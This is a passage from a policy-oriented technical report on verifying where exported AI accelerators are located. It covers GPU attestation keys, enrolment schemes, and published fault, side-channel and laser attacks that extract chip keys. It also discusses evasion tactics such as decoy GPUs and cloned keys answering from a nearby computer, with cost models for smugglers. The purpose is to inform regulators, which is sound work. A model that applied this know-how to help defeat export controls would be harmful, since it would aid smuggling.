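Nvidia has reasons to keep the system limited. When it first announced the software, Nvidia called it optional and read-only and said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". China's cybersecurity regulator had asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Publishing the details of a timing check would let outsiders assess both that concern and the method's accuracy, but it would also show smugglers what delay they had to beat.

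### Protection from the host and protection from the owner

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects the customer renting a server (the tenant) from the server's operator (the host). Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system aims to prevent the host from reading the tenant's code and data, prevent the host from altering them, and withstand "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on the server's data and memory connections. They place sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope.

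That division makes sense for a tenant. A cloud provider that dismantled GPUs to spy on a customer would risk its whole business. If the host cuts the power, the tenant loses service but keeps its secrets, because the GPU destroys its temporary encryption keys when it resets.

Tracking needs protection from the owner, who is often the host. Such an owner wants the permanent identity key, not a tenant's data, and can attack the GPU without harming any customer. The owner can also refuse to answer, which the tenant's security model doesn't cover but a regulator has to treat as a possible violation.

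Even the protection from basic physical attacks depends partly on other companies. Nvidia encrypts the data that passes between the processor and the GPU, but it relies on Intel and AMD to protect the server's main memory, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. TEE.fail defeated those memory protections. Intel and AMD do not promise the protection from basic physical attacks that Nvidia's white paper sets as a goal.

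Protecting tenants can also make tracking harder. A BMC can normally provide an inventory of the GPUs in its server, but Hopper and Blackwell GPUs protect tenants by restricting the BMC to anonymous information about the card's health. This makes the BMC less useful to a regulator as a second source for a GPU's identity.

Nvidia's promises to tenants don't cover attacks by an owner with a good laboratory. The fused key may well resist such attacks, but a regulator would need independent tests to know.

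### How much a higher cost of evasion helps

Avellar and Grunewald's standard, that a check need only make evasion costlier, is also their answer to such weaknesses. How far a higher cost helps depends on the size of the smuggling operation. Suppose an evasion method costs *F* to develop and *c* to apply to each accelerator. For *N* accelerators, the cost per unit is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $500,000 and *c* is $200. A smuggler with ten accelerators would pay $50,200 per accelerator, which may be more than each is worth. A smuggler with a thousand would pay $700 per accelerator. A high development cost therefore deters small operations, but only a high cost per unit deters one on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case.

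The two halves of Fleet Intelligence, attestation and the operator's own statement of location, differ greatly by this measure. On GPUs that support it, attestation forces a smuggler to deal with the key of every missing unit. The operator's statement adds almost nothing to *F* or *c*. If Nvidia also required the GPU to sign a timed challenge from a nearby server, that would rule out long-distance relays, which are cheap to repeat.

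The GPU's key could also make physical inspections more reliable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a first screening and then confirm the result by requesting a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. Inspectors would have to make sure the attestation came from the machine in the room, since a relay could defeat this check too.

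## Keys fused into the computing die

Nvidia's GPUs hold their identity key on the computing die, so an owner cannot unplug the key and move the chip without it. How much a regulator can rely on this depends on how the key got onto the die, which circuits can use it, and when the registry recorded it.

### Fuses and physically unclonable functions

Dies of the same design have identical circuits, so each one needs something unique to identify it, usually a random key or seed in its fuses. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and keeps the matching public key so it can issue a certificate.

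A fused secret stays on the die when the power is off, so an owner with a good laboratory could look for it there. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret by deriving it from manufacturing variation. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When a cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually push it the same way each time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from die to die, and even the manufacturer cannot choose it.

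Some cells are inconsistent, but a key has to be exactly right. Suppose each cell departs from its usual value in 5% of start-ups (an invented figure). A 256-bit key read directly from 256 cells would be correct in only about two start-ups in a million. If the die instead uses 15 cells for each bit and takes a majority vote, the key is wrong in only about one start-up in 20,000. Real designs use more efficient error correction and store some non-secret correction data.

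The secret in a physical unclonable function (PUF) isn't written into the die, so factory equipment can't write the same secret into two dies. The factory still has to start each die once to read its public key. Fuses and PUFs are equivalent for transplanting because both tie the secret to the die.

### How DICE derives a key for each stage of start-up

Most of the code that runs on a die can change, and some of it will have flaws, so letting all of it use the permanent secret is risky. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard limits this risk by giving each stage of start-up code its own key. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also standardises the TPM.

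The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the process. When the device starts, the engine reads the device secret *u* and computes *H*(*c*₁), a digest of the first program it is about to run. It then combines them:

*k*₁ = *F*(*u*, *H*(*c*₁)).

*F* is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from *k*₁ to *u*. The engine blocks access to *u*, erases any copies from memory and passes *k*₁ to the program. That program can do the same for the next one:

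*k*₂ = *F*(*k*₁, *H*(*c*₂)).

Each stage can turn its value into a key pair for signing. Any change to either program produces a different *k*₂, so altered firmware can't sign with the genuine version's key.

This also helps a manufacturer recover from a flaw in the second program. If the flaw leaks *k*₂, fixing the program changes its digest, which gives the device a new key without any change to its fuses. But the leaked key still matches its old certificate, so a tracking scheme has to reject answers presented as coming from the flawed version. Otherwise, an owner could keep using the leaked key.

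DICE doesn't guarantee that the secret exists only on the die. The manufacturer can install it by any method that meets the standard, and according to the standard, the manufacturer or even the owner may know it. An owner who knew the secret could compute every key derived from it. A regulator would therefore need to know both whether the chip uses DICE and how the manufacturer installed the secret.

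### Caliptra, an open design

Caliptra is a public design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own dies. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification. Its publisher, the industry group CHIPS Alliance (2025), says Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The circuit takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its keys and certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

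Caliptra stores its seed in fuses in encrypted form. When the chip powers up, the hardware decrypts the seed with a key that only the hardware has, derives the device's identity from it and erases the decrypted copy. It then creates a series of keys, each of which certifies the next:

| Key | What goes into it | What changes it | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory identity (IDevID) | The device secret | Nothing | The manufacturer |
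| Owner identity (LDevID) | The device secret and random values in spare fuses | The owner fills more of the spare fuses | The factory identity key |
| First firmware key (AliasFMC) | The owner identity's secret, the first firmware and the debugging state | A firmware update or a switch to debugging | The owner identity key |
| Runtime key (AliasRT) | The first firmware's secret and the main firmware | A firmware update | The first firmware key |

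The owner identity protects a buyer against someone who stole the device secret before delivery. The thief could recompute the factory key, but not the owner key, which also depends on values added later. In chip tracking, however, the owner is the adversary and can change the owner key by adding new values, so a registry should record the factory identity.

The security of the factory identity depends on the factory. CHIPS Alliance warns that equipment there might write the same secret into several devices, leak it, or replace a chip's certificate request with one containing somebody else's key. Caliptra 2.0 lets the chip generate its own random seed and protects the certificate request from tampering. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends an isolated manufacturing network for the authority that signs the certificate. The signing stage would also be a convenient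 time to copy the public key into an export registry.

Caliptra's design is open, so outsiders can check it. The security consultancy NCC Group (2023) reviewed its code for Microsoft, including the protection of the device secret, and found that the developers had correctly fixed all the problems in its report. The review is little evidence of how well a finished chip resists laboratory attacks, because Caliptra leaves the physical countermeasures to each chip maker.

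### How an H100 proves its identity

Nvidia publishes much less about its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), reconstructed the H100's process by intercepting the messages between the GPU and its software. They could examine the certificates and reports directly, but they had to infer what happens inside the die from patents, talks and the behaviour of Nvidia's driver. According to their account, the process works as follows:

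1. At the factory, Nvidia burns the device identity key into the die's fuses and issues a certificate for its public half.
2. When the GPU starts, unchangeable boot code on the die runs first. At each stage, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
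4. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the factory's signing authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root.
5. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
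6. The GPU produces a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records with digests of items such as firmware and configuration, plus a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
7. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digests with reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions.

Nvidia designed this check for customers who want to know whether a GPU is safe to use, so it fails if even one digest is unexpected. A regulator could be more lenient, because a GPU with an unfamiliar configuration has still proved which unit it is, provided its firmware isn't a version known to leak keys. Treating every mismatch as a missing chip would produce many false alarms after routine updates.

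Public sources disagree about which part of the die signs the report. The H100 has three small processors that could do it: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. Gu and colleagues interpret Nvidia's patents as assigning the task to SEC2 and giving only SEC2 access to the identity key. They report that *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 conference talk by Nvidia and Microsoft engineers Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, assigned it to the FSP. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* attributes the signature to software in an isolated section of the GSP.

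Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions between processors as its designs evolved. They consider the difference irrelevant to security because all three candidate processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. The difference doesn't matter for transplanting, because an owner can't remove any of them without taking the die. But a regulator who sets a time limit needs to know which processor signs and what else it does, because both affect the minimum signing time.

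The person asking in the same forum thread suspected that the external root of trust, a separate chip on the board, signed the GPU's report, which would have put the signing key outside the GPU. According to the reply, this chip checks the FSP's firmware at start-up but does not sign the report. It can still issue signed statements about itself and the board's flash memory, so a tracking scheme has to make sure it is challenging the GPU rather than this chip.

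### Why an owner should not be able to transplant a fused key

The argument that nobody can transplant this kind of identity has three premises:

1. The private key never leaves the die.
2. The same die does the computing.
3. Nobody can cut the die into one piece that signs and another that computes.

If all three hold, an owner has to leave the computing die in Johor to use its key to respond from there, unless a relay can meet the time limit.

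There is little public evidence about whether the key has ever existed outside the die. Nvidia's assurance about Blackwell's key doesn't cover the factory. Nvidia says it keeps the H100's public key, which suggests that it doesn't keep the private one, but it doesn't say whether the die generated that key or received it from factory equipment. If the equipment generated it, a dishonest employee could have copied it before the GPU was sold. A regulator could settle this by inspecting the factory process.

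After a chip is sold, the threat is that its owner will extract the key in a laboratory. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU package carries a high risk of permanently damaging the silicon. This risk deters smugglers more than spies, because a smuggler needs the die to keep working.

The H100 satisfies the second premise. Its package has one computing die, and according to the forum reply, all three candidate processors are on it. The memory dies in the package don't sign anything. Packages with several computing dies are harder to assess, because an identity on one die may not stay with the others.

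The premise that nobody can divide the die is the strongest of the three. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, and if Nvidia's identity circuit is about the size of Caliptra's, it takes up only 0.03% of that area. Cutting it out would still be hard, because a smuggler would need both pieces to work afterwards. The cut-out piece would need power, a clock signal, firmware and a connection to the outside, and the wiring for these runs through the rest of the die. The remainder would be useless without the GSP, which starts the GPU and manages its resources.

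If the premises are true, the die has to stay at the declared site, but it may no longer be able to do useful computing. Chip makers routinely sell dies with some faulty parts switched off. For example, the full H100 design has 144 blocks of computing units, and the version for eight-GPU servers uses 132 of them. The processors that handle identity are separate from these blocks, so they may keep working after the computing units fail.

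### A broken GPU that still answers

Suppose the company in Johor owns two H100s. GPU A's computing units have failed, but it can still sign. GPU B works perfectly. The company wants to run B in China and use A, which is worth little, as a decoy.

If Nvidia enrols every GPU at the factory, this fails. The registry already has a public key for each unit, *p*_A and *p*_B, and a record of who bought it. When the landmark server challenges B with a random number *m*, the company can have A sign it. However, A can only sign with its own private key, *s*_A, so the verifier computes

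Verify(*p*_B, *m*, Sign(*s*_A, *m*)) = no.

GPU A's answer can prove only that GPU A is in Johor. The registry should receive an answer from each GPU, but it has none from GPU B. A replacement supplied under warranty wouldn't help the company either, because it would have its own key and registry entry.

If keys are enrolled at installation, however, the company can substitute broken GPUs for the ones it diverts. Suppose the registry knows that the company bought 1,000 H100s but learns their keys only when the company connects them. The company sends 50 new GPUs to China without connecting them, buys 50 broken H100s that can still sign, and enrols those instead. The registry then has 1,000 valid keys and receives 1,000 answers from Johor.

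The cryptography works correctly in this case. Nvidia's certificates show that each enrolled unit is a genuine H100, but not that it works or belongs to this shipment. The signed report doesn't reveal the problem either if its digests cover only firmware and configuration, because a broken GPU can load the right firmware. Certificate expiry also won't reliably rule out old identities. Caliptra's factory certificates, for example, are valid until the end of 9999.

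The substitution works only under certain conditions:

- The broken GPU has to start far enough to sign. During start-up, the H100 loads control firmware into the GPU's own memory, so one with failed memory might not get that far.
- Its key must not already be in the registry. Otherwise, the same key would appear under two owners or at two sites.
- The registry must not compare the new keys with a list from the manufacturer of the units in that shipment.

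The last condition is the easiest for a regulator to remove. Nvidia already has the public keys, so it could attach them to its sales records and send them to the registry before delivery. If buyers still had to enrol their own GPUs, an inspector could catch broken units by giving each GPU a computing task during installation. But this would take far more labour than matching two lists, and the owner could still swap the GPU later if nobody had recorded its key.

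The supply of broken GPUs also limits the number of decoys. If 2% of a fleet of 10,000 fails each year and a third of those can still sign, the fleet yields about 67 possible decoys a year. That might interest a small smuggler but wouldn't cover thousands of diverted chips. A large smuggling network would have to buy broken units from many owners, which would add to its cost per accelerator. Older, cheaper GPUs wouldn't work, because the certificate chain also identifies the model.

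Caliptra's factory and owner identities show the same difference between enrolment at the factory and enrolment at installation. CHIPS Alliance expects a buyer to register the owner identity when a device arrives, and warns the buyer not to rely on the factory identity alone when deciding whether to trust the device. This is sensible when the buyer wants to keep impostors out, but if the buyer might cheat, the manufacturer has to supply the list of keys.

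### Computing without attestation

A fused key does not stop an untracked GPU from working. According to Nvidia, none of the H100's confidential-computing features are active in its standard mode. An owner can train a model in this mode without ever requesting an attestation report. The 50 diverted GPUs in the example could therefore run normally in China without a registry ever challenging them.

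The H100 can make computing partly depend on attestation. In confidential mode, it doesn't accept ordinary GPU programs until the customer's software marks it as ready, normally after a successful attestation check. But the customer's software makes that decision, and whoever controls the server can turn this mode off. Revocation makes verifiers reject the GPU's certificate but doesn't stop the GPU, so an owner who never asks a verifier can continue computing.

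## Extracting keys from silicon by induced faults, side channels and probing

A key inside the computing die ties an accelerator to its declared site only if nobody can extract the key. An owner with a copy could run the GPU in China while an ordinary computer at the declared site, say in Johor, used the copy to answer every challenge in time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that prove their own location.

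Researchers have extracted secrets from other processors by disturbing the chip until it skips a check, by inferring the secret from the chip's power use, radiation or timing, and by reading the circuits with a laser or an ion beam.

### How each method reaches a key

A chip computes correctly only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and electromagnetic field. Briefly exceeding these limits can induce a fault, in which a bit flips or the processor skips an instruction. Attackers usually target a check that protects the key, such as the one that stops a chip from running firmware without the manufacturer's signature. A chip that skips this check will run the attacker's program, which can then copy the key. Most attempts fail without harming the chip, so the attacker can restart it and try again.

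A side channel is information that leaks from a chip while it works normally. Power use, radiation and computing time can all vary slightly with the data. Signing is a particular risk because a small leak can reveal the whole key. ECDSA, the signature scheme AMD uses to identify its server processors, shows why. To sign a message with digest *h*, the chip picks a new secret random number *k*, computes a public number *r* from it, and then computes

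*z* = (*h* + *rs*)/*k* mod *n*,

where *s* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *z*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

*s* = (*kz* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

Even a few bits of each *k* can be enough to recover the key if the attacker collects many signatures, and an owner can request as many as it likes from its own GPU. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Moghimi and colleagues, who found that signing times depended on secret values in an Intel TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM. Both companies fixed the problem with firmware updates. Making the signing time independent of the secret also helps a location check, because the landmark server has to allow for less variation.

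Direct reading uses instruments that chip makers built for finding manufacturing defects. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a laser microscope can scan the transistors through the back of the die and detect which ones are switched on. An ion beam can cut into the chip to expose or reconnect its wiring. Some laboratories remove a chip's layers one by one and photograph them to work out the design. This destroys the chip, but a smuggler could destroy a few GPUs to learn where the key is and then use a less destructive method on the rest.

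The table compares what the methods require. The prices come from the studies discussed below.

| | Induced faults | Side channels | Direct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The running chip on its board | The running chip, or sometimes only software on the same machine | The back of the die or its inner layers |
| Expertise | Electronics and firmware | Cryptography and statistics | Chip failure analysis |
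| Equipment | Under $200 in the cheapest attacks | From a timer to laboratory sensors | $100,000 to $1 million, or about $300 an hour to rent |
| Chips destroyed | Usually none | Usually none | None with some laser methods, but removing layers destroys the chip |

### Fault attacks on AMD and Nvidia processors

The closest precedent for stealing an accelerator's identity is an attack on AMD's server processors. Each contains a secure processor, a small core that starts before the main ones and signs attestations. Its signing key comes from a secret in the die's fuses, much like the H100's. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked one server processor from each generation that supported AMD's confidential computing at the time (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). They briefly lowered the voltage while the start-up code was checking AMD's public key. When this worked, the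 secure processor accepted the researchers' key instead of AMD's and ran their firmware.

Only 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded in the final tests, but each attempt took about three seconds, so the average wait for a success was less than an hour. The main equipment cost under $50. The researchers needed access to the circuit board but did not have to open the processor's package.

They extracted the secrets behind the processors' endorsement keys, AMD's name for the keys that prove a processor is genuine. For chip tracking, this amounts to cloning the processors' identities. To prove they had the keys, they signed the title of their paper with them and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers.

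AMD cannot revoke the older type of endorsement key, which never changes. It designed a newer type to limit the damage from a leak by making the key depend on the firmware's version number. In simplified form, with a single version number *v* that can go up to 255, the secret for each version is a one-way function of the secret for the next:

*s*ᵥ = *H*(*s*ᵥ₊₁).

If a flaw in version 7 leaks *s*₇, a thief can compute the secrets for version 7 and everything older, but not for version 8. Once AMD has fixed the flaw, its customers can protect themselves by requiring version 8. Buhren and Krachenfels got around this protection because they could give their own firmware any version number. They chose 255, which gave them the secret from which all the others follow, and could then compute a valid key for every version AMD might release. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

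Jacob and colleagues later used the same weakness against the TPMs inside AMD's Ryzen processors for personal computers. These TPMs are programs running on the secure processor. On three Zen 2 and Zen 3 systems, they obtained enough secret material to decrypt everything the TPM stored, including private keys. Their equipment cost less than $200, and with practice they needed two to three hours for each new device. AMD couldn't easily repair processors it had already sold, because the weakness was in the hardware and the unchangeable start-up code.

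In Zen 3, AMD had closed a gap that let attackers read the chip's secret directly. The researchers got around this by having the hardware perform the first step of the key calculation and copying the result, which was just as useful. Blocking direct reads of a secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can still make the hardware use it.

Both results matter for tracking proposals, such as Avellar and Grunewald's, that would put the key in a TPM or something similar. Placing the TPM inside the processor prevents transplanting but does not by itself prevent cloning. Jacob and colleagues point out that, because the underlying secret never changes, someone could extract it before a device reaches its user. A dealer could likewise copy an accelerator's identity before selling it.

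Nvidia's Tegra X2, a 2016 chip that combines ordinary processor cores with a small GPU, had a similar weakness. Tesla used the chip for driver assistance and Mercedes-Benz used it for in-car displays. It contained a hidden start-up program for Nvidia's own testing, which Nvidia disabled with fuses in the chips it sold. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, induced a fault that switched the program back on and used it to run their own code with the highest privileges. They then copied the protected start-up code and the keys that decrypt the next stage of firmware.

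The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the researchers had narrowed their search, the attack worked reliably in under ten seconds. Nvidia repeated the experiment, confirmed that the X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable, and said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Nvidia's statement doesn't establish that its data-centre GPUs have the same countermeasures or that the countermeasures work.

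### Reading a key with a laser

A key in fuses or encrypted storage may be hard to read directly, but the chip has to copy it into ordinary memory cells to use it. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues showed that an attacker can read such cells without knowing the chip's layout (*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, 2021).

Researchers loaded hundreds of random keys into a chip under their control and took a laser image of the chip for each one. They then trained neural networks to recognise the bits of the key in the images. The networks learned where the key was and how each bit looked. The targets were a battery-powered key memory, the general memory of a small microcontroller, and registers, which are the small memory cells that hold data during processing. In the key memory, the networks located all 256 bits of the key. For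 individual bits, the best networks made no errors on images not used in training.

However, those images came from the training chip. The researchers expected little difference between chips of the same model, but they did not extract an unknown key from another chip.

They estimated that the equipment would cost about $1 million, or $100,000 for a simpler version, and that renting it with an operator would cost $300 an hour. At that rate, the training images cost about $500 for the key memory and $52,000 for the hardest case, in which random data surrounded the key. An attacker pays for the training images only once per chip model. Another image of the key memory took two minutes, or about $10 of rented time.

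The method has two limits that matter for GPUs. It requires a training chip whose key the attacker can change at will, which Krachenfels and colleagues accept rules out keys written once into fuses. It also requires memory cells large enough for the laser to tell apart. Their laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, and the smallest cells they read measured 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres. Memory cells in a current GPU are far smaller, so each spot would cover many of them. A special lens can reduce the spot to about 0.2 micrometres, and the researchers thought neural networks might separate the overlapping signals, but they had not tried this.

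Others have read write-once memory itself. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, held a public contest to extract a secret from such memory in its RP2350 microcontroller and announced the winners in January 2025. Most of them used induced faults, but the security company IOActive read the stored bits using an ion beam. Unlike the contest winners, a smuggler would also need the chip to keep working after the secret was recovered.

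### The evidence on data-centre GPUs

None of these attacks targeted a data-centre GPU. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that adversaries could extract the keys in Nvidia's GPUs with ion beams or laser microscopes. They cite Krachenfels and colleagues for the laser method but do not extract a key themselves. In TEE.fail, the attack on server memory described earlier, the researchers used a genuine GPU's answer without extracting its key.

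The evidence that keys can be extracted from the GPUs is therefore indirect. It consists of attacks on simpler or older chips and Nvidia's statement that its confidential-computing system isn't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart also think existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A large smuggling network has less expertise than a state, but it can hire a laboratory to do the extraction work.

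Fault attacks seem the most worrying for export control, because they have been cheap, left the chip working and succeeded against chips from two major manufacturers. They worked on AMD's processors and the Tegra X2 but might not work on an H100, which has different start-up code and may have better protection. None of these studies tested an H100, but that is only weak evidence that it is secure, because the GPUs are expensive to experiment on and a smuggler who found a working method would have no reason to publish it.

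### Shared secrets and per-chip secrets

The damage from a successful extraction depends on how many chips hold the same secret. The Tegra X2's read-only memory appears to have room for 63 keys, which Nvidia can assign to equipment manufacturers so that they can send encrypted secrets to a factory they don't fully trust. Every X2 contains the same read-only memory, so anyone who extracted a manufacturer's key from one chip could use it against all of that manufacturer's X2 products. Nvidia couldn't change the key in chips it had already made.

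Every chip has a different identity key, so extracting one key doesn't reveal any others. This did little to protect AMD's cloud customers, because they would accept an attestation from any genuine AMD processor. An attacker could buy one processor, extract its key and use it to impersonate a secure server anywhere. But if a tracking registry holds every unit's public key, an owner who wants to divert a thousand GPUs has to extract a thousand keys.

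Some designs encrypt each chip's unique secret with a key that many chips share. In 2024, the security researcher Mark Ermolov reported extracting a fused key from an older, low-cost Intel processor. Intel replied that the key was still encrypted and that decrypting it would put only that one machine at risk. But if a whole product line used the same encryption key, an attacker who obtained it could remove this layer of protection from every chip. A regulator therefore needs to ask both whether the identity key is unique and what protects it.

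An attacker also has to do the research only once per GPU model, because GPUs of the same model share a layout and start-up code. After that, extracting each chip's secret takes labour and machine time, and occasionally ruins a die.

### The cost of copying a fleet's keys

The earlier formula for the cost of evasion, *F*/*N* + *c*, can include the risk of ruining the GPU. Let *F* be the cost of developing the attack, *N* the number of accelerators, *w* the work on each one, *q* the probability of destroying it and *P* its price. The cost per accelerator is then

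*F*/*N* + *w* + *qP*.

Suppose each accelerator costs $30,000 and the smuggler has three possible methods. All the figures are invented.

- Extracting a shared secret costs $2 million and lets the smuggler compute every unit's key at almost no further cost.
- A fault attack costs $1 million to develop. Each GPU then takes three hours of a technician's time at $100 an hour, and 1% of the GPUs are ruined, so *w* and *qP* are $300 each.
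- A laser attack costs $2 million to develop. Each GPU then takes ten hours on a rented machine at $300 an hour, and 10% are ruined, so *w* and *qP* are $3,000 each.

| Cost per accelerator | 100 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | $20,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Fault attack on each GPU | $10,600 | $1,600 | $700 |
| Laser attack on each GPU | $26,000 | $8,000 | $6,200 |

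If a diverted accelerator earns the smuggler an extra $10,000, none of the methods is profitable for 100 accelerators, but all of them are for 1,000. A per-chip secret is therefore not enough to stop a large operation if extracting it takes only a few hours. In this example, the fault attack on 1,000 GPUs costs less than extracting the shared secret, because the fault attack is cheaper to develop.

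The risk of ruining a GPU can matter as much as the price of the equipment. With 1,000 GPUs, the laser attack stops being profitable when it destroys more than one in six. The laser work would also take 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months on one machine running day and night, and the GPUs would lose value in the meantime. The fault attack would take 3,000 hours, or about nine months for two technicians.

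Cloning also makes the decoys very cheap, because the smuggler doesn't need a spare GPU for each missing one. A single ordinary computer can hold thousands of keys and sign with whichever one the landmark server requests. It can also sign a report that describes the correct firmware, whatever software it is running. A check over the network would therefore not detect the missing GPUs, though an inspector who visited the site would.

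### When two devices use the same key

Suppose the owner keeps a copy of a GPU's key on a computer in Johor and sends the GPU to China. Both machines can produce valid signatures with the same public key and certificates, so no one can tell from a signature which machine made it.

A registry can detect the copy if both devices answer at about the same time. Suppose two landmark servers are a distance *D* apart, and their timing checks put the key within *d*₁ of one and *d*₂ of the other. If

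*d*₁ + *d*₂ < *D*,

no single device could have given both answers. Singapore and Tokyo, for example, are about 5,300 kilometres apart. If a server in each city receives an answer within 5 milliseconds, each answer came from within 500 kilometres, so two devices must hold the key. A relay can't cause a false alarm here, because it only makes answers slower. The answers do have to be close together in time, since someone could fly a single GPU between the two cities in a few hours.

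A careful smuggler would avoid this by keeping the GPU in China from responding while the copy in Johor answers every challenge. The registry then receives the same responses it would from an honest owner.

The clone may not have to be in Johor. An earlier example allowed 45 milliseconds for an answer because the GPU needed at least 40 to sign. An ordinary computer might sign in 1 millisecond, which would leave 44 for the signal to travel there and back. That is enough for 4,400 kilometres each way, so the computer could answer the server in Singapore from Hainan. An answer that arrived sooner than any GPU could sign would be suspicious, but the smuggler can program the computer to wait. A landmark server can safely subtract the GPU's signing time only if the key is certain to be still inside the GPU.

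Someone therefore has to find the copy another way. Customs officers might seize the GPU abroad and have it sign, or an inspector in Johor might find a computer in the GPU's place. A foreign customer might request an attestation from the diverted GPU, but a registry would learn of this only if the customer's verifier reported the result.

Once the manufacturer knows about the copy, it can revoke the certificate. The owner can then no longer pass the check in Johor and has to show the GPU to an inspector, although the GPU in China can continue computing.

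Revocation is harder when a regulator learns that an extraction method exists but not who has used it. Revoking the whole product line would make every honest owner fail the check too. Requiring new firmware helps if the smuggler has stolen only a key derived from the old firmware, but not if they have extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, as Buhren and Krachenfels did. In that case, the regulator would have to treat the chips' answers as weaker evidence and rely more on inspections until owners had replaced the affected GPUs.

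### Countermeasures and their limits

Chip makers can detect induced faults, make them less likely to succeed, or limit what an attacker gains from them. Smart cards, such as bank cards, have had these protections since around 2000. The protections are harder to apply to large processors, which use more power and have several power supplies.

One defense is to build voltage sensors into the die and shut the chip down when they detect a disturbance. Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor another. Bittner and colleagues consider it promising but warn that some disturbances might cause a fault without triggering the sensors. Moving the voltage regulators onto the die would make the supply harder to reach, but attackers can also induce faults with electromagnetic pulses.

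Start-up code can repeat its important checks so that an attacker can't bypass them by making the chip skip one instruction. This slows the chip slightly, and nobody has a complete model of the faults that might occur. The code also has to be right before production, because the manufacturer can change little or none of it afterwards.

After the Tegra X2 attack, Nvidia suggested that equipment makers cover the sensitive parts of their boards with hard resin or metal shielding. This might deter a thief with little time, but the owner of a GPU has plenty. Bittner and colleagues also note that an attacker could move the chip to a custom board that has neither.

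Buhren and Krachenfels propose limiting what an attacker gains from a fault by deriving AMD's keys from a digest of the firmware, as DICE does, instead of its version number. But every update, however minor, would then also change an honest owner's key. The protection also depends on the chip hiding its permanent secret before the firmware starts, and a fault might prevent that. On the Tegra X1, the predecessor of the X2, several researchers used a fault to skip the instruction that hides the start-up code.

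Splitting a key into parts makes side-channel attacks harder. For example, a chip can replace each key bit with two random-looking bits that give the real one when combined but reveal nothing alone. A laser image, however, captures both. In a preliminary test on the key memory, neural networks trained by Krachenfels and colleagues combined the two bits correctly for every pair tested, but for only some pairs on the microcontroller. An opaque coating on the back of the die, with a circuit to detect its removal, would block the laser, but in 2021 the researchers knew of no version ready for mass production.

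Scher and Thiergart describe a more drastic defence, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This would suit export control well, because a smuggler who triggered it would lose the valuable chip. But the enclosure would have to withstand years of heat, transport and routine repairs without destroying an honest owner's $30,000 GPU.

Before relying on a GPU model's identity key, a regulator could pay independent laboratories to attack sample GPUs, or require a public contest like Raspberry Pi's, because a manufacturer's description isn't enough to judge these defences. The laboratories should report how long it takes to extract the key from each additional GPU once they have a working method, and how many of the GPUs can still compute afterwards. The regulator could then estimate what cloning would cost a smuggler with a thousand GPUs.

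## Keys in separate security chips on the board

A manufacturer that doubts its GPU can protect an identity key could put the key in a separate security chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a TPM "or similar solution", which would allow this. Independent laboratories have tested security chips for many years, but no one outside Nvidia can say that the key in an H100 has had such testing. However, an owner can separate a security chip from the GPU without touching the computing die.

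### What security chips do

A secure element is a small chip that generates keys, stores them and signs with them. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers deliberately keep these chips simple because a chip with few functions is easier to check and harder to attack. Bank cards, electronic passports and USB tokens for logging in to websites contain secure elements. A TPM does the same job for a computer and also records which software the computer has loaded.

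An external root of trust is more active, because it checks another chip's firmware before that chip can run it. The H100's is the CEC1736 from the American company Microchip, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* mentions firmware for the same part on a Dell server's H100 modules. Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield Family* recommends these chips for processors and GPUs that load their firmware from external flash, a separate memory chip that keeps its contents without power.

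Start-up with such a part typically works as follows, though Nvidia may have changed the details for its own modules:

1. The security chip starts from unchangeable code, which checks the chip's own firmware.
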